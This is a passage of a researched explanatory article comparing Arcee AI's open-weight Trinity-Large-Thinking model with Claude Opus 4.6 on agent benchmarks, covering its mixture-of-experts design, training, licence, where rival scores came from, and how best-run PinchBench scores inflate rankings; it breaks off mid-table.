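# Trinity-Large-Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6: how the agent benchmark results compare

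## What is Trinity-Large-Thinking, and what was claimed for it?

Trinity-Large-Thinking is a large language model that Arcee AI, a start-up in San Francisco, released on 1 April 2026. Arcee built it to run agents, which are programs that use a language model to work through a task over many steps by operating other software. Anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. On the day of release, Arcee announced that the model had come second on PinchBench, a test of everyday agent tasks, behind Claude Opus 4.6 from the much larger company Anthropic. Arcee also said its model cost about 96% less than Opus 4.6. Others repeated the comparison, sometimes in stronger words than Arcee had used.

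Mark McQuade founded Arcee in 2023. At first the company adapted models trained by others, mostly Meta's Llama and those of the French company Mistral, to its customers' data. In July 2025 it put most customer work aside and focused on training its own models, with thirteen people working on them every day. McQuade explained the change in January 2026 in Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, an interview by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. He said that Meta had pulled back, that the best downloadable models increasingly came from China, and that many of Arcee's American customers were not comfortable using Chinese models. VentureBeat reported that Arcee had 30 staff at the time of the April release and had raised just under $50 million since its founding.

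### Open weights and the licence

A language model consists mostly of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. A company that does so can run the model in its own data centre, train it further, and keep using it if the supplier raises prices or withdraws it. Many writers call such models "open source", though strictly that phrase also covers the training code and data. Claude Opus 4.6 is closed, which means that Anthropic keeps the weights and customers send text to its servers, paying by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word.

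Arcee released Trinity-Large-Thinking under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence. On 29 May 2026 it moved the whole Trinity family, including earlier releases, to OpenMDW-1.1, which the Linux Foundation (2026) had published the day before, so articles from April 2026 give the old licence. In *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1*, Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins (2026), explained that Apache 2.0 suits code, but a model release also includes weights, configuration files, test materials and sometimes data.

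Little changes for most users, who may still host the model, retrain it, sell products built on it, and distil it, which means training a smaller model on its outputs. *For Approval*, a mailing-list submission to the Open Source Initiative, describes the differences. OpenMDW-1.1 explicitly covers database rights and trade secrets, places no restriction on a model's outputs, and drops Apache's requirement to state any changes made. It also has a wider termination clause, which copyright claims can trigger as well as patent claims.

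### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that gives it instructions and tools and runs the loop of tool calls and results. Arcee AI's model card, the page that accompanies the download, includes a short example in which a customer cancels a subscription.

The harness gives the model an instruction to act as a customer-service agent and a description of two functions. One looks up a customer by email address, and the other cancels a subscription but requires a customer ID. The customer asks to cancel and gives an email address but no ID. The model first writes a reasoning trace, working text in which it can establish that it needs the ID before cancelling. It then writes a tool call, a structured request that names the lookup function and supplies the email address.

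The model cannot run the function itself, so the harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation (customer C2001, Jane Doe, Premium plan, active) and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model now has the customer ID, so it writes a second tool call to cancel the subscription. The harness runs that too and returns a success message. On the third pass, the model writes an ordinary sentence telling the customer that the subscription has ended. That output contains no tool call, so the loop stops.

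This is one of the easiest kinds of agent task, and it still takes three passes. On longer tasks, a wrong argument in one call can spoil every later step, so a model that writes excellent prose may still be a poor agent.

The harness running Trinity-Large-Thinking must put each reasoning trace back into the conversation before the next pass. Arcee warns that if the harness drops the traces, the model can lose continuity on complex tasks and produce malformed tool calls, such as a call placed inside the trace, where the harness does not look for one. The same weights can therefore produce agents of quite different quality, depending on how the harness handles the traces.

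### The model's design

Trinity-Large-Thinking has about 398 billion parameters. An ordinary model of that size would use all of them for every token, but this one uses only about 13 billion because it is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, give the details. The model has 60 layers. The first six are ordinary, and each of the other 54 holds 256 experts plus one shared expert that processes every token. When a token reaches one of these 54 layers it has the form of a list of 3,072 numbers, *u*. A component called the router compares *u* with a learned list *e*ᵢ for each expert *i* and computes a score between 0 and 1:

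*s*ᵢ = σ(*u* · *e*ᵢ)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into that range. The router adds a correction *b*ᵢ to each score and picks the four experts with the highest totals. The layer then adds the outputs of those four, weighted by their uncorrected scores, to the output of the shared expert. The correction is meant to spread tokens evenly during training, so that no expert is overloaded or unused.

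Arcee's first attempts at the big run failed in this way, with some experts collapsing and the model no longer improving. Sirovatka and colleagues then made six changes at once, including a smoother rule for updating *b*ᵢ, and training became stable. They had no time to test the changes separately, so nobody knows which of them fixed the problem.

Trinity-Large-Thinking uses about 13 billion of its 398 billion parameters for each token, or about 3.3%. VentureBeat gave the share as 1.56%, which is the share of experts used (four out of 256). Based on the layer sizes in the technical report, the selectable experts hold roughly 391 billion parameters in all, and the four that a token uses in each layer add up to about 6 billion. About 7 billion more are in parts that run for every token: the shared experts, the six ordinary layers, the vocabulary tables, and the attention layers, which relate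 each token to earlier ones.

Trinity's arithmetic per token is close to that of a 13-billion-parameter model, and VentureBeat put it at two to three times the speed of its peers on the same hardware. This is also a large part of why Arcee can sell access cheaply. But all 398 billion parameters have to be in memory, since the next token may need any of the experts. Even at one byte per parameter, that takes about 400 gigabytes, far more than a laptop has. Sirovatka and colleagues ran their speed tests on a server with eight Nvidia H200s, processors that each cost tens of thousands of dollars. A reasoning model also writes its trace before it answers, so the user waits and pays for those tokens too.

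The attention layers also reduce computation. Three of every four attend to only the latest 4,096 tokens, and the fourth attends to the whole text. This suits agents, whose conversations grow with every tool result. Arcee gives the model's context limit as 512,000 tokens. It trained on texts half that long, but found that the base model could still retrieve planted facts almost perfectly at the full length.

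### Training the base model

Arcee trained the base model on 17 trillion tokens using 2,048 Nvidia B300 processors. The run took 33 days and cost about $20 million, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*; VentureBeat gives the same price. But Arcee itself said, in a statement quoted by Interconnects, that the $20 million covered four models over six months, including salaries, data, storage and computing. Dina (2026), in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*, also applies the sum to Arcee's whole 2025 line-up. On either account, the run itself must have cost less. It was still a large bet, since McQuade had about $30 million in the bank when the project began.

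### From Preview to Thinking

A base model does little more than continue text. Post-training trains it to follow instructions, usually in two stages. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a checking program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

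Arcee first gave Trinity Large light fine-tuning, then a short stage of reinforcement learning, and released the result at the end of January 2026 as Trinity-Large-Preview. The fine-tuning data already included agent work. Sirovatka and colleagues had run coding tasks in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and recorded every edit, tool call and test result so that the model would learn the cycle of changing code and testing it. Preview answered without a reasoning trace. Atkins told Interconnects that the name reflected "a whole month of extra RL that we want to do", and conceded that Arcee's reinforcement learning still needed much more work.

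That work took about two months. Atkins (2026) writes in the launch post, *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, that it improved and scaled up both stages of post-training, using 1,152 Nvidia H100 processors. According to the model card, the training data consisted of tool-calling records, multi-step agent tasks and chains of reasoning. The architecture stayed the same, but the model now writes a reasoning trace before it answers or calls a tool, and it was trained far more on using tools. Atkins credits these changes with steadier behaviour in long agent runs and cleaner instruction following.

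On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Preview scored 24.4% and the Thinking version 96.3%. Some of that gain came before the final two months. In January, Atkins was already quoting scores in the mid-eighties for a checkpoint still in training, so a fairly strong reasoning version existed when Preview came out. It is harder to tell how extensive the practice with tools was. In the same interview, Atkins said Arcee was "not there yet" on models that make a hundred tool calls before they reply, and that this goal would come after the last round of training on Trinity Large. The launch post nonetheless presents the model as one for "long-horizon agents", but doesn't give the length of the practice tasks.

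The technical report dates from February, before the Thinking version existed. Sirovatka and colleagues wrote that they were "constrained to a relatively light post-training phase" because most of their time on the cluster had gone to the base model, and that readers should treat the result as a preliminary release. Both remarks explicitly refer to Preview. The Decoder mistakenly applied them to Trinity-Large-Thinking, reporting that its fine-tuning had been short and that Arcee considered the current version preliminary. Atkins calls the Thinking version "the official release". The report remains a good source on the architecture and the base model, which the two versions share, but its remarks about light post-training do not excuse weak results from the Thinking version.

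### The rival models

Arcee's model card compares Trinity-Large-Thinking with four other models on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Claude Opus 4.6 is the only closed model of the four, and the other three are Chinese models with open weights. GLM-5 comes from Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, whose earlier GLM-4.5 was the target Arcee had set for its own base model. MiniMax-M2.7 comes from MiniMax, a Shanghai company that Atkins singled out in January for its long reinforcement learning runs. Kimi-K2.5 comes from Moonshot AI in Beijing, whose Kimi models have around a trillion parameters, more than twice as many as Trinity.

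### What was claimed

Arcee's central claim concerns one benchmark. Atkins wrote that Trinity-Large-Thinking "scores #2 on PinchBench", "just behind Opus-4.6", at a price roughly 96% lower. PinchBench, built by Kilo, a coding tools company, measures how well a model completes everyday tasks inside OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent program that runs on whichever model the user chooses. The claim is therefore limited to one harness, and also to one date, since the summary above the post includes the words "at launch". The 96% compares list prices per output token, not the cost of a finished task.

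Atkins also claimed more broadly that "on many axes" Trinity-Large-Thinking is "the strongest open model ever released outside of China". This is harder to check because he does not name the axes. The claim also cannot be tested against Arcee's own table, because the only open-weight competitors on the model card are GLM-5, MiniMax-M2.7 and Kimi-K2.5, which are all Chinese. In VentureBeat's comparison with American open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and Google's Gemma 4 both scored higher than Trinity on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. That comparison is unreliable because its table mixes scores from different benchmarks in a single row, and trailing on one benchmark would not disprove a claim about "many axes".

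The claim was stronger on Product Hunt, a website where people announce new products. The tagline of *Trinity-Large-Thinking by Arcee* was "The first open model as performant as Opus 4.6, 96% cheaper". This claims equal performance without naming a benchmark, whereas Arcee had said that the model ranked second to Opus 4.6 on PinchBench. The launch comment below the tagline, which appears under the name Kilo Code, is more careful and repeats Arcee's statement almost word for word. Kilo makes PinchBench, so the comment is not an independent opinion of how much the ranking matters.

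The Decoder's headline described an open reasoning model that "rivals Claude Opus in agent tasks". That is broader than Arcee's claim about PinchBench, but narrower than Product Hunt's tagline because it is limited to agent tasks. Later in the article, The Decoder wrote that general reasoning "is a different story", with Trinity trailing Opus 4.6 by about 13 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond and about 6 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge.

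Arcee aimed the model at agents that developers had begun to run around the clock, which need a model that stays coherent, uses tools reliably, and is cheap enough to keep running. It had not promised to match Opus everywhere. Atkins wrote that, given its money and timetable, the company did not expect to produce "the best open coding model in the world overnight", and that it did not regard coding as the only problem worth solving.

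## What did Arcee's own comparison table show?

Arcee's launch table, published on its model card, shows Trinity-Large-Thinking beating Claude Opus 4.6 on two of nine benchmarks and trailing it on the other seven. Both wins are on τ²-bench, in which a model acts as a customer-service agent with tools, rules and a simulated customer.

The rows below are ordered from Trinity's largest lead over Opus to its largest deficit. Scores are percentages, margins are in percentage points, and the last column shows Trinity's rank among the five models.

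| Benchmark | What it tests | Trinity | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5 | MiniMax-M2.7 | Kimi-K2.5 | Margin over Opus | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Airline | Handling airline bookings for a simulated customer | 88.0 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | +6.0 | 1 |
| τ²-bench Telecom | Talking a simulated customer through technical support | 94.7 | 92.1 | 98.2 | 84.8 | 95.9 | +2.6 | 3 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 52.3 | 53.1 | 72.3 | 75.7 | 70.2 | −0.8 | 5 |
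| PinchBench | Everyday tasks inside OpenClaw | 91.9 | 93.3 | 86.4 | 89.8 | 84.8 | −1.4 | 2 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96.3 | 99.8 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 96.3 | −3.5 | 2 (tied) |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad academic knowledge | 83.4 | 89.1 | 85.8 | 80.8 | 87.1 | −5.7 | 4 |
| BFCL v4 | Calling functions correctly | 70.1 | 77.0 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 68.3 | −6.9 | 4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real bugs in software projects | 63.2 | 75.6 | 72.8 | 75.4 | 70.8 | −12.4 | 5 |
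| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 76.3 | 89.2 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | −12.9 | 5 |

Trinity ranks first only on Airline and last on IFBench, SWE-bench Verified and GPQA-Diamond. Its deficits are also larger than its leads. Opus scored 12.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, which means it solved about 62 more of the 500 problems. Arcee published these results even though the full table shows that Trinity does not match Opus overall.

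### Which rows count as agent tests?

Whether Trinity rivalled Opus "in agent tasks" depends on which rows one counts. These are simple averages of the scores above:

| Rows averaged | Trinity | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5 | MiniMax-M2.7 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both τ²-bench rows and PinchBench | 91.5 | 89.1 | 88.4 | 84.9 | 86.9 |
| The same, plus BFCL v4 | 86.2 | 86.1 | 84.0 | 81.3 | 82.3 |
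| The same, plus BFCL v4 and SWE-bench Verified | 81.6 | 84.0 | 81.7 | 80.1 | 80.0 |
| All nine | 79.6 | 83.5 | 82.4 | 80.4 | 82.3 |

On the narrowest choice of benchmarks, Trinity scores highest of the five models, 2.4 points ahead of Opus. Adding BFCL v4 brings Trinity and Opus level. Adding SWE-bench Verified puts Opus 2.4 points ahead of Trinity, with GLM-5 a fraction of a point above Trinity. Over all nine rows of the table, Trinity ranks last.

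So the verdict depends mostly on SWE-bench Verified, and it is hard to argue that this is not an agent test. To compare language models, SWE-bench gives each one a command line and runs it in "a simple ReAct agent loop", so each model works as an agent in the ordinary sense. The better argument for leaving the row out is that not everyone needs an agent for coding. Atkins had written that Arcee did not expect to lead in coding, and someone who wants an agent to sort email may not care how well it repairs Python libraries. The 12-point gap does matter to anyone choosing a coding agent.

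The Decoder described the agent results as strong based on Airline, PinchBench and AIME 2025, which involves no agent work. Its article did not discuss BFCL v4 or SWE-bench Verified, where Trinity's results were weaker.

The averages are only a rough guide, since points on different benchmarks aren't equivalent. They also count τ²-bench twice. If its two rows are counted as one, Trinity's lead on the narrowest set of benchmarks falls from 2.4 points to about 1.5, and its deficit when BFCL v4 and SWE-bench Verified are included grows from 2.4 points to 4.1.

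### Trinity against the Chinese models

Like Trinity, the three Chinese models are to some degree cheaper to run than Opus and available for anyone to download, so for many buyers they are more relevant competitors to Trinity than Opus is. Trinity leads MiniMax-M2.7 on five rows and trails on four. It leads GLM-5 on three and trails on six. It leads Kimi-K2.5 on three, trails on five and ties on AIME 2025.

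Trinity-Large-Thinking scores higher than the other three open-weight models, GLM-5, MiniMax-M2.7 and Kimi-K2.5, on Airline (by 7.5 to 8.0 points) and PinchBench (by 2.1 to 7.1). It scores lower than all three on SWE-bench Verified (by 7.6 to 12.2 points) and GPQA-Diamond (by 5.3 to 10.6). On Telecom, it is 9.9 points above MiniMax-M2.7 but 1.2 below Kimi-K2.5 and 3.5 below GLM-5. The four models are within 2.5 points of each other on BFCL v4.

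Trinity nearly matched Opus on IFBench, scoring 52.3 to Opus's 53.1, but this is poor evidence that Trinity follows instructions well, because Opus is weak on this test. The Chinese models in the table scored between 70.2 and 75.7, about 20 points higher than both. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs the same benchmarks on many models, found that Opus 4.6 scored about 5 points lower on IFBench than its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

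### Where the figures for Opus 4.6 came from

In its only note on method, a footnote to the SWE-bench Verified row, Arcee states that all models ran in version 2 of mini-SWE-agent, the SWE-bench team's minimal harness. It gives no source, reasoning setting or number of runs for the other eight rows. Readers have to work out where the rivals' scores came from by looking for the same numbers elsewhere.

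Some of the Opus figures match Artificial Analysis's results, which Dataconomy's *Claude Opus 4.6 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort)* (2026) reproduces. Others match the official SWE-bench leaderboard or the results Anthropic published in the model's *System Card* (2026).

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 in Arcee's table | Outside tester | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Telecom | 92.1 | 92.1 (Artificial Analysis) | 99.3 |
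| IFBench | 53.1 | 53.1 (Artificial Analysis) | none |
| GPQA-Diamond | 89.2 | 89.6 (Artificial Analysis) | 91.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6 | 75.6 (SWE-bench) | 80.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 99.8 | none | 99.8 |

The Telecom and IFBench figures match Artificial Analysis's exactly, so Arcee very probably took them from there. The GPQA-Diamond figure is close but not identical. Dataconomy prints it as "896%", evidently missing a decimal point. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis kept all three tests when it revised its combined index of model ability, so it had a reason to have these figures.

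The AIME 2025 figure is consistent with Anthropic's 99.79%. Anthropic warned that this score may be inflated because the training data could have included answers to the competition.

Anthropic's reported scores for Opus 4.6 are higher than those in Arcee's table on three rows: by 7.2 points on Telecom, 5.2 on SWE-bench Verified and 2.1 on GPQA-Diamond. Using Anthropic's figures, Trinity trails Opus by 4.6 points on Telecom instead of leading by 2.6, and its deficit grows to 17.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 15.0 on GPQA-Diamond.

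The other four Opus scores can't have come from the system card. It has no results for PinchBench, BFCL v4 or MMLU-Pro, though it does report a score of 91.1 on MMMLU, a different test in 14 languages other than English. Anthropic deliberately left out τ²-bench Airline because it had earlier reported loopholes in the airline's written policy that the benchmark's maintainers had not yet dealt with. Trinity's biggest win over Opus is therefore on a test that Anthropic considered too flawed to report, and the source of the Opus score is unknown.

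### Where the Chinese models' figures came from

The SWE-bench Verified row is the easiest to trace for the Chinese models. The SWE-bench team ran a large batch of current models on its shared harness in February 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the results in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* because the labs had not produced them. His chart shows Opus 4.6 at 75.6 and GLM-5 at 72.8, the same scores as in Arcee's table.

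Willison's chart labels Kimi-K2.5 71.4, whereas Arcee has 70.8. The leaderboard's own chart had no numbers on its bars, so Willison added them with an AI browser tool, and the labels seem to be off by one place from the seventh bar down. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026), which took its values from the site's data, gives Kimi-K2.5 70.8, as does Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a collection of published scores.

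Arcee probably copied the three scores that match the leaderboard to the decimal, and ran Trinity in the same harness. A model's score usually changes a little between runs, so Arcee is unlikely to have run all five models itself, though its footnote could be read that way. The MiniMax score must come from somewhere else, because the February leaderboard lists the earlier MiniMax-M2.5, at 75.8, while Arcee gives 75.4 for MiniMax-M2.7.

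GLM-5's Telecom score of 98.2 agrees with the 98% in *GLM-5 Scales Up*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site that draws on Artificial Analysis. Arcee's table doesn't indicate where most of the other Chinese models' scores came from.

The AIME 2025 scores may come from different numbers of runs. The competition has 30 questions, so GLM-5's 93.3 and MiniMax-M2.7's 80.0 match single runs with 28 and 24 correct answers. No whole number of correct answers out of 30 gives 96.3 or 99.8, so the scores for Trinity, Kimi-K2.5 and Opus must be averages over several runs. The GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.7 scores may also be averages, but if each model had only one run, luck played a larger part in its score.

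### Why mixed sources weaken the comparison

A benchmark score depends on the test set-up as well as the model. When two scores come from different testers, the gap between them may partly reflect differences in harness, prompt, reasoning setting and number of runs. A small lead can therefore disappear or reverse when one tester measures both models.

This happens with Telecom, where Arcee's table compares its own score of 94.7 for Trinity with an Opus score that matches Artificial Analysis's. But Artificial Analysis also tested Trinity, and Design for Online's *Arcee AI* (2026) reproduces its result of 90.1. Trinity trails Opus by 2.0 points when both scores come from Artificial Analysis, and by 4.6 when each score comes from the model's own maker. Trinity leads only when Arcee's score for it is compared with Artificial Analysis's score for Opus.

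The same check puts Trinity ahead on IFBench. Artificial Analysis gave it 56.3, which is 4.0 points above Arcee's figure and 3.2 above Opus's score. On GPQA-Diamond, Artificial Analysis gave Trinity 75.2 and Opus 89.6, which widens the gap slightly to 14.4 points. When one tester scores both models, the order reverses on two of the three rows, once in Trinity's favour and once against it. That looks more like noise from mixed sources than an attempt to flatter Trinity, but it means Arcee's table can't settle which model is ahead when the margin is 2 or 3 points.

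Reasoning settings can move a score further than that. Opus 4.6 can run with its reasoning switched off, and Dataconomy's *Claude Opus 4.6 (Non-reasoning, High Effort)* (2026) reproduces Artificial Analysis's results for that mode:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6, maximum effort | Opus 4.6, no reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Telecom | 92.1 | 84.8 | 7.3 |
| IFBench | 53.1 | 44.6 | 8.5 |
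| GPQA-Diamond | 89.6 | 84.0 | 5.6 |

With the scores from the right-hand mode, Arcee could have shown Trinity leading Opus by 9.9 points on Telecom and 7.7 on IFBench. It used the maximum-effort scores instead, which was fairer. However, there is no standard way to correct for the setting. GLM-5 scored 98% on Telecom with reasoning and 97% without, so the setting hardly mattered for that model.

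Anthropic and Artificial Analysis disagree by 7 points about Opus on Telecom. Both ran the model at maximum reasoning effort, so effort does not explain the gap. Artificial Analysis' version of the test is not simply harder either, because GLM-5 reached 98% on it and the current leader in Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* has 99.1%. Something in Artificial Analysis' set-up seems to have suited Opus less well than other models, or Anthropic's set-up suited Opus unusually well. One lucky run is unlikely to explain the gap, because Anthropic averaged its score over five runs.

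The harness similarly affects scores on SWE-bench Verified. Wizwand lists scores for the same models in mini-SWE-agent and in the fuller SWE-agent harness. Kimi-K2.5 scores 70.8 in the first and 73.2 in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, rises from 68.4 to 76.0, while Claude Opus 4.5 rises only from 77.8 to 78.2. Prompts also have some effect. Anthropic raised Opus 4.6's score from 80.8 to 81.4 by telling it, among other things, to use its tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times.

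Opus's 75.6 in Arcee's table is a better comparison for Trinity than Anthropic's 80.8 because Trinity also ran in the minimal harness. Other models show a similar drop. For example, MiniMax-M2.5 scores 75.8 on the shared harness, compared with 80.2 on Steel.dev, which collects published scores.

SWE-bench Verified is therefore the best-controlled row in the table, but it has two problems. The leaderboard lists GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5 as running with high reasoning but gives no setting for Opus 4.6. SWE-bench also warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of its harness are not necessarily comparable, because version 2 has the model make structured tool calls, while version 1 extracted commands from the model's text. Only Arcee's footnote indicates that all five scores come from version 2. Neither problem is likely to account for a 12-point gap.

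The scores in this row also went out of date quickly. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent, GLM 5.3 at 95.4% and Kimi K3 at 93.4%.

The choice of source also affects the average that favoured Trinity most, which covers both τ²-bench rows and PinchBench. With Arcee's figures, Trinity leads by 91.5 to 89.1. With Anthropic's Telecom score for Opus, the two models tie at 91.5. If both Telecom scores come from Artificial Analysis, Trinity leads by 90.0 to 89.1, but only because the average includes Airline. On Telecom and PinchBench alone, Trinity trails by 91.0 to 92.7.

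### The LiveCodeBench figure

Arcee claims "state-of-the-art agentic performance" in the highlights above the table in its model card, citing scores of 94.7% on τ²-bench, 91.9% on PinchBench and 98.2% on LiveCodeBench. The τ²-bench figure is Trinity's Telecom score, which ranks third in the table behind GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5, and its PinchBench score ranks second.

The third has no visible support. LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, does not appear in the table of nine benchmarks, Atkins's launch post or the separate list of evaluation results on the card's page. Arcee gives no source for the score, no rival's score for comparison and no description of the set-up.

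The card's LiveCodeBench score of 98.2 may be a copying error, because the same number appears in the table as GLM-5's score on τ²-bench Telecom. The match could also be a coincidence, since a model that scores 96.3% on competition mathematics might also do very well on programming puzzles. Arcee has edited the card since launch to name the newer licence, but the LiveCodeBench claim is still there, and a copy of the card on Dell's model site repeats it. Until Arcee publishes the result behind it, the figure should not count in a comparison with Opus, especially not as evidence of agent ability, which LiveCodeBench was not designed to measure.

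## What does second place on PinchBench mean?

When Arcee announced second place, it compared Trinity-Large-Thinking's 91.9% with Claude Opus 4.6's best score from any run, 93.3%. PinchBench had 23 tasks at the time, so the 1.4-point gap is about a third of one task. Scores on the leaderboard varied so much from run to run that a gap of this size can't show which model is better. Trinity's lead over the models below it was just as small. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a best-run score of 90.5% a week before the launch.

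### The 23 tasks

PinchBench keeps the harness, OpenClaw, fixed and changes the model inside it. Kilo Code's *Claw-some AI Agent Testing* describes each task in a line, and they fall roughly into these groups:

| Kind of work | Tasks | Number | Points at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and summarising | Summarise a document; find facts in project notes; merge research documents into a daily summary; analyse spreadsheets; explain a technical PDF simply; answer questions about a research report | 6 | 26.1 |
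| Web research | Report a share price; find five technology conferences; survey a software market | 3 | 13.0 |
| Writing | Write a 500-word blog post; decline a meeting by email; make robotic AI text sound natural | 3 | 13.0 |
| Email and calendar | Create a calendar event; sort emails by urgency; search an email archive | 3 | 13.0 |
| Code and files | Write a weather script; set up a project folder; write a script from the settings in a file | 3 | 13.0 |
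| OpenClaw add-ons | Install an add-on; find and install one for weather | 2 | 8.7 |
| Other | Generate an image; recall facts across sessions; answer a greeting | 3 | 13.0 |

Each of the 23 tasks is worth about 4.3 of the 100 points, so the greeting, which only checks that the agent works, counts as much as the market survey. Only three tasks are mainly about code, which helps explain how Trinity could rank second on PinchBench and last on SWE-bench Verified.

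### From prompt to score

A Chinese-language guide, *PinchBench · Kilo Code 出品的 OpenClaw Agent Benchmark*, shows how the calendar task works. The agent receives a request for a meeting and has to turn it into a calendar file. OpenClaw keeps the file and a transcript of the session. A Python function then looks for the file, searches the transcript for the right tool call, and checks five details:

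- The event has the correct date.
- It starts at 3 pm.
- The attendees include bob@example.com.
- The title is "Q3 Review".
- The description mentions the product launch and revenue.

Each detail scores 0 or 1. If they count equally, a model that gets everything right except the attendee scores 0.8 on the task. Most of the other tasks are short too, an estimated 5 to 20 turns each. PinchBench is therefore weak evidence of how well the model works for the "long-horizon agents" for which Arcee recommended it.

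The overall score is the plain mean of the task scores, according to PinchBench's instructions:

*S* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

Here *s*ᵢ is the score on task *i*, and *n* is the number of tasks in the results file, which is 23 for a full run. Forgetting the attendee lowers the overall score by 0.2 ÷ 23, or about 0.9 percentage points. Opus's lead over Trinity is therefore equal to one or two such mistakes across the whole benchmark.

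An LLM judge grades work that a Python function can't assess, such as the quality of a blog post, and some tasks combine both methods. The judge scores each weighted criterion in a rubric as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If it marked every criterion one level lower on a single task that it alone grades, the overall score would fall by 1.1 points, which is most of the gap between Trinity and Opus.

The judge was also a Claude model. A copy of PinchBench's instructions from early April 2026 lists the default judge as Claude Opus 4.5, the direct predecessor of first-placed Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.5 gives higher scores to work in its own family's style, the grading favoured Opus 4.6 over Trinity. This possible bias would be easy to test. By mid-April, PinchBench was saving the transcript of every task and letting users choose a judge from another company, so anyone with the transcripts could grade the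 same work with both judges.

### Best-run scores and average scores

PinchBench's leaderboard lists each model's best-run score and average score, as ustack's *PinchBench* describes. Arcee's table has one unlabeled PinchBench figure per model. Wizwand's *Real-World Agent on PinchBench* (2026) and AIToolly's *PinchBench* (2026), which reproduces the top five as of 25 March, both copy the leaderboard's figures from March 2026. They show which score Arcee's table uses, at least for Opus and GLM-5.

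| Model | Wizwand, best | Wizwand, average | AIToolly, best | AIToolly, average | Arcee's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4 | 82.3 | 93.3 | 82.9 | 93.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.5 | 81.6 | 90.5 | 81.8 | not included |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 87.1 | 81.8 | 89.0 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| GLM-5 | 86.4 | 80.3 | not in top five | not in top five | 86.4 |

Arcee's figures for Opus and GLM-5 are identical to those models' best-run scores and 6 to 10 points above their averages. MiniMax-M2.7's 89.8 is slightly above its best score in late March, which is consistent with a higher-scoring run before 1 April. Kimi-K2.5's 84.8 is well above the average of 80.1 that OpenClaw Report (2026) recorded in March. Arcee therefore almost certainly used best-run scores for all four rival models.

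The top models ranked quite differently on average scores than on best runs. Opus led MiniMax-M2.7 by 4.3 points on best runs but only 0.4 on averages. Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen model had a better best run than its 397-billion-parameter one (90.0 against 89.1) but a worse average (78.5 against 80.4). Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super was first in OpenClaw Report's list of averages at 84.7, ahead of Opus at 80.8, but it does not appear in AIToolly's top five.

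A model's best-run score cannot fall as it is run more times on the same version of a benchmark. OpenClaw Report lists Opus's best score as 86.3, Wizwand as 87.4 and AIToolly as 93.3. Wizwand's entry has the latest date, 29 March, but its figures are probably older than AIToolly's because they are lower. Across the three sources, Opus's average rose only from 80.8 to 82.9, while one unusually good run raised its best score by about 6 points. Without that run, Trinity's 91.9 would have put it first, ahead of Opus.

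### How extra runs raise a best-run score

Suppose a model's scores follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, which measures how widely the runs spread. The expected best of *n* runs is then

*μ* + *c*ₙ*σ*

where *c*ₙ depends only on the number of runs. It is 0 for one run, 0.56 for two, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. With a mean of 82 and a standard deviation of 5, the expected scores are:

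| Number of runs | Expected best-run score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0 |
| 2 | 84.8 |
| 5 | 87.8 |
| 10 | 89.7 |
| 20 | 91.3 |

All five rows describe the same model. If one company ran it five times and another twenty times, the second would expect to report a score 3.5 points higher, which is more than twice the gap between Trinity and Opus.

The leaderboard suggests a standard deviation of roughly 5. AIToolly counted 608 runs of 50 models, or about 12 each, and the best-run scores of the top five were on average 9.2 points above their average scores. If each had 12 runs, that gap implies a standard deviation of about 5.6. The true figure may be somewhat lower, since these five models led the list because they'd had very good runs. With a standard deviation of 5, it would take about 100 runs of each model to distinguish two whose true averages differ by 1.4 points.

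Much of that spread probably comes from differences in set-up and from broken runs, not from the models. Wizwand's *Task Performance Evaluation on PinchBench v1.2.0* (2026) lists April results for GLM-5 with its weights stored at different precisions. Wizwand's *Task Performance Evaluation on PinchBench v2.0.0* (2026) lists the same set-ups. The third set-up is called QuantClaw.

| GLM-5 set-up | v1.2.0, best | v1.2.0, average | v2.0.0, best | v2.0.0, average |
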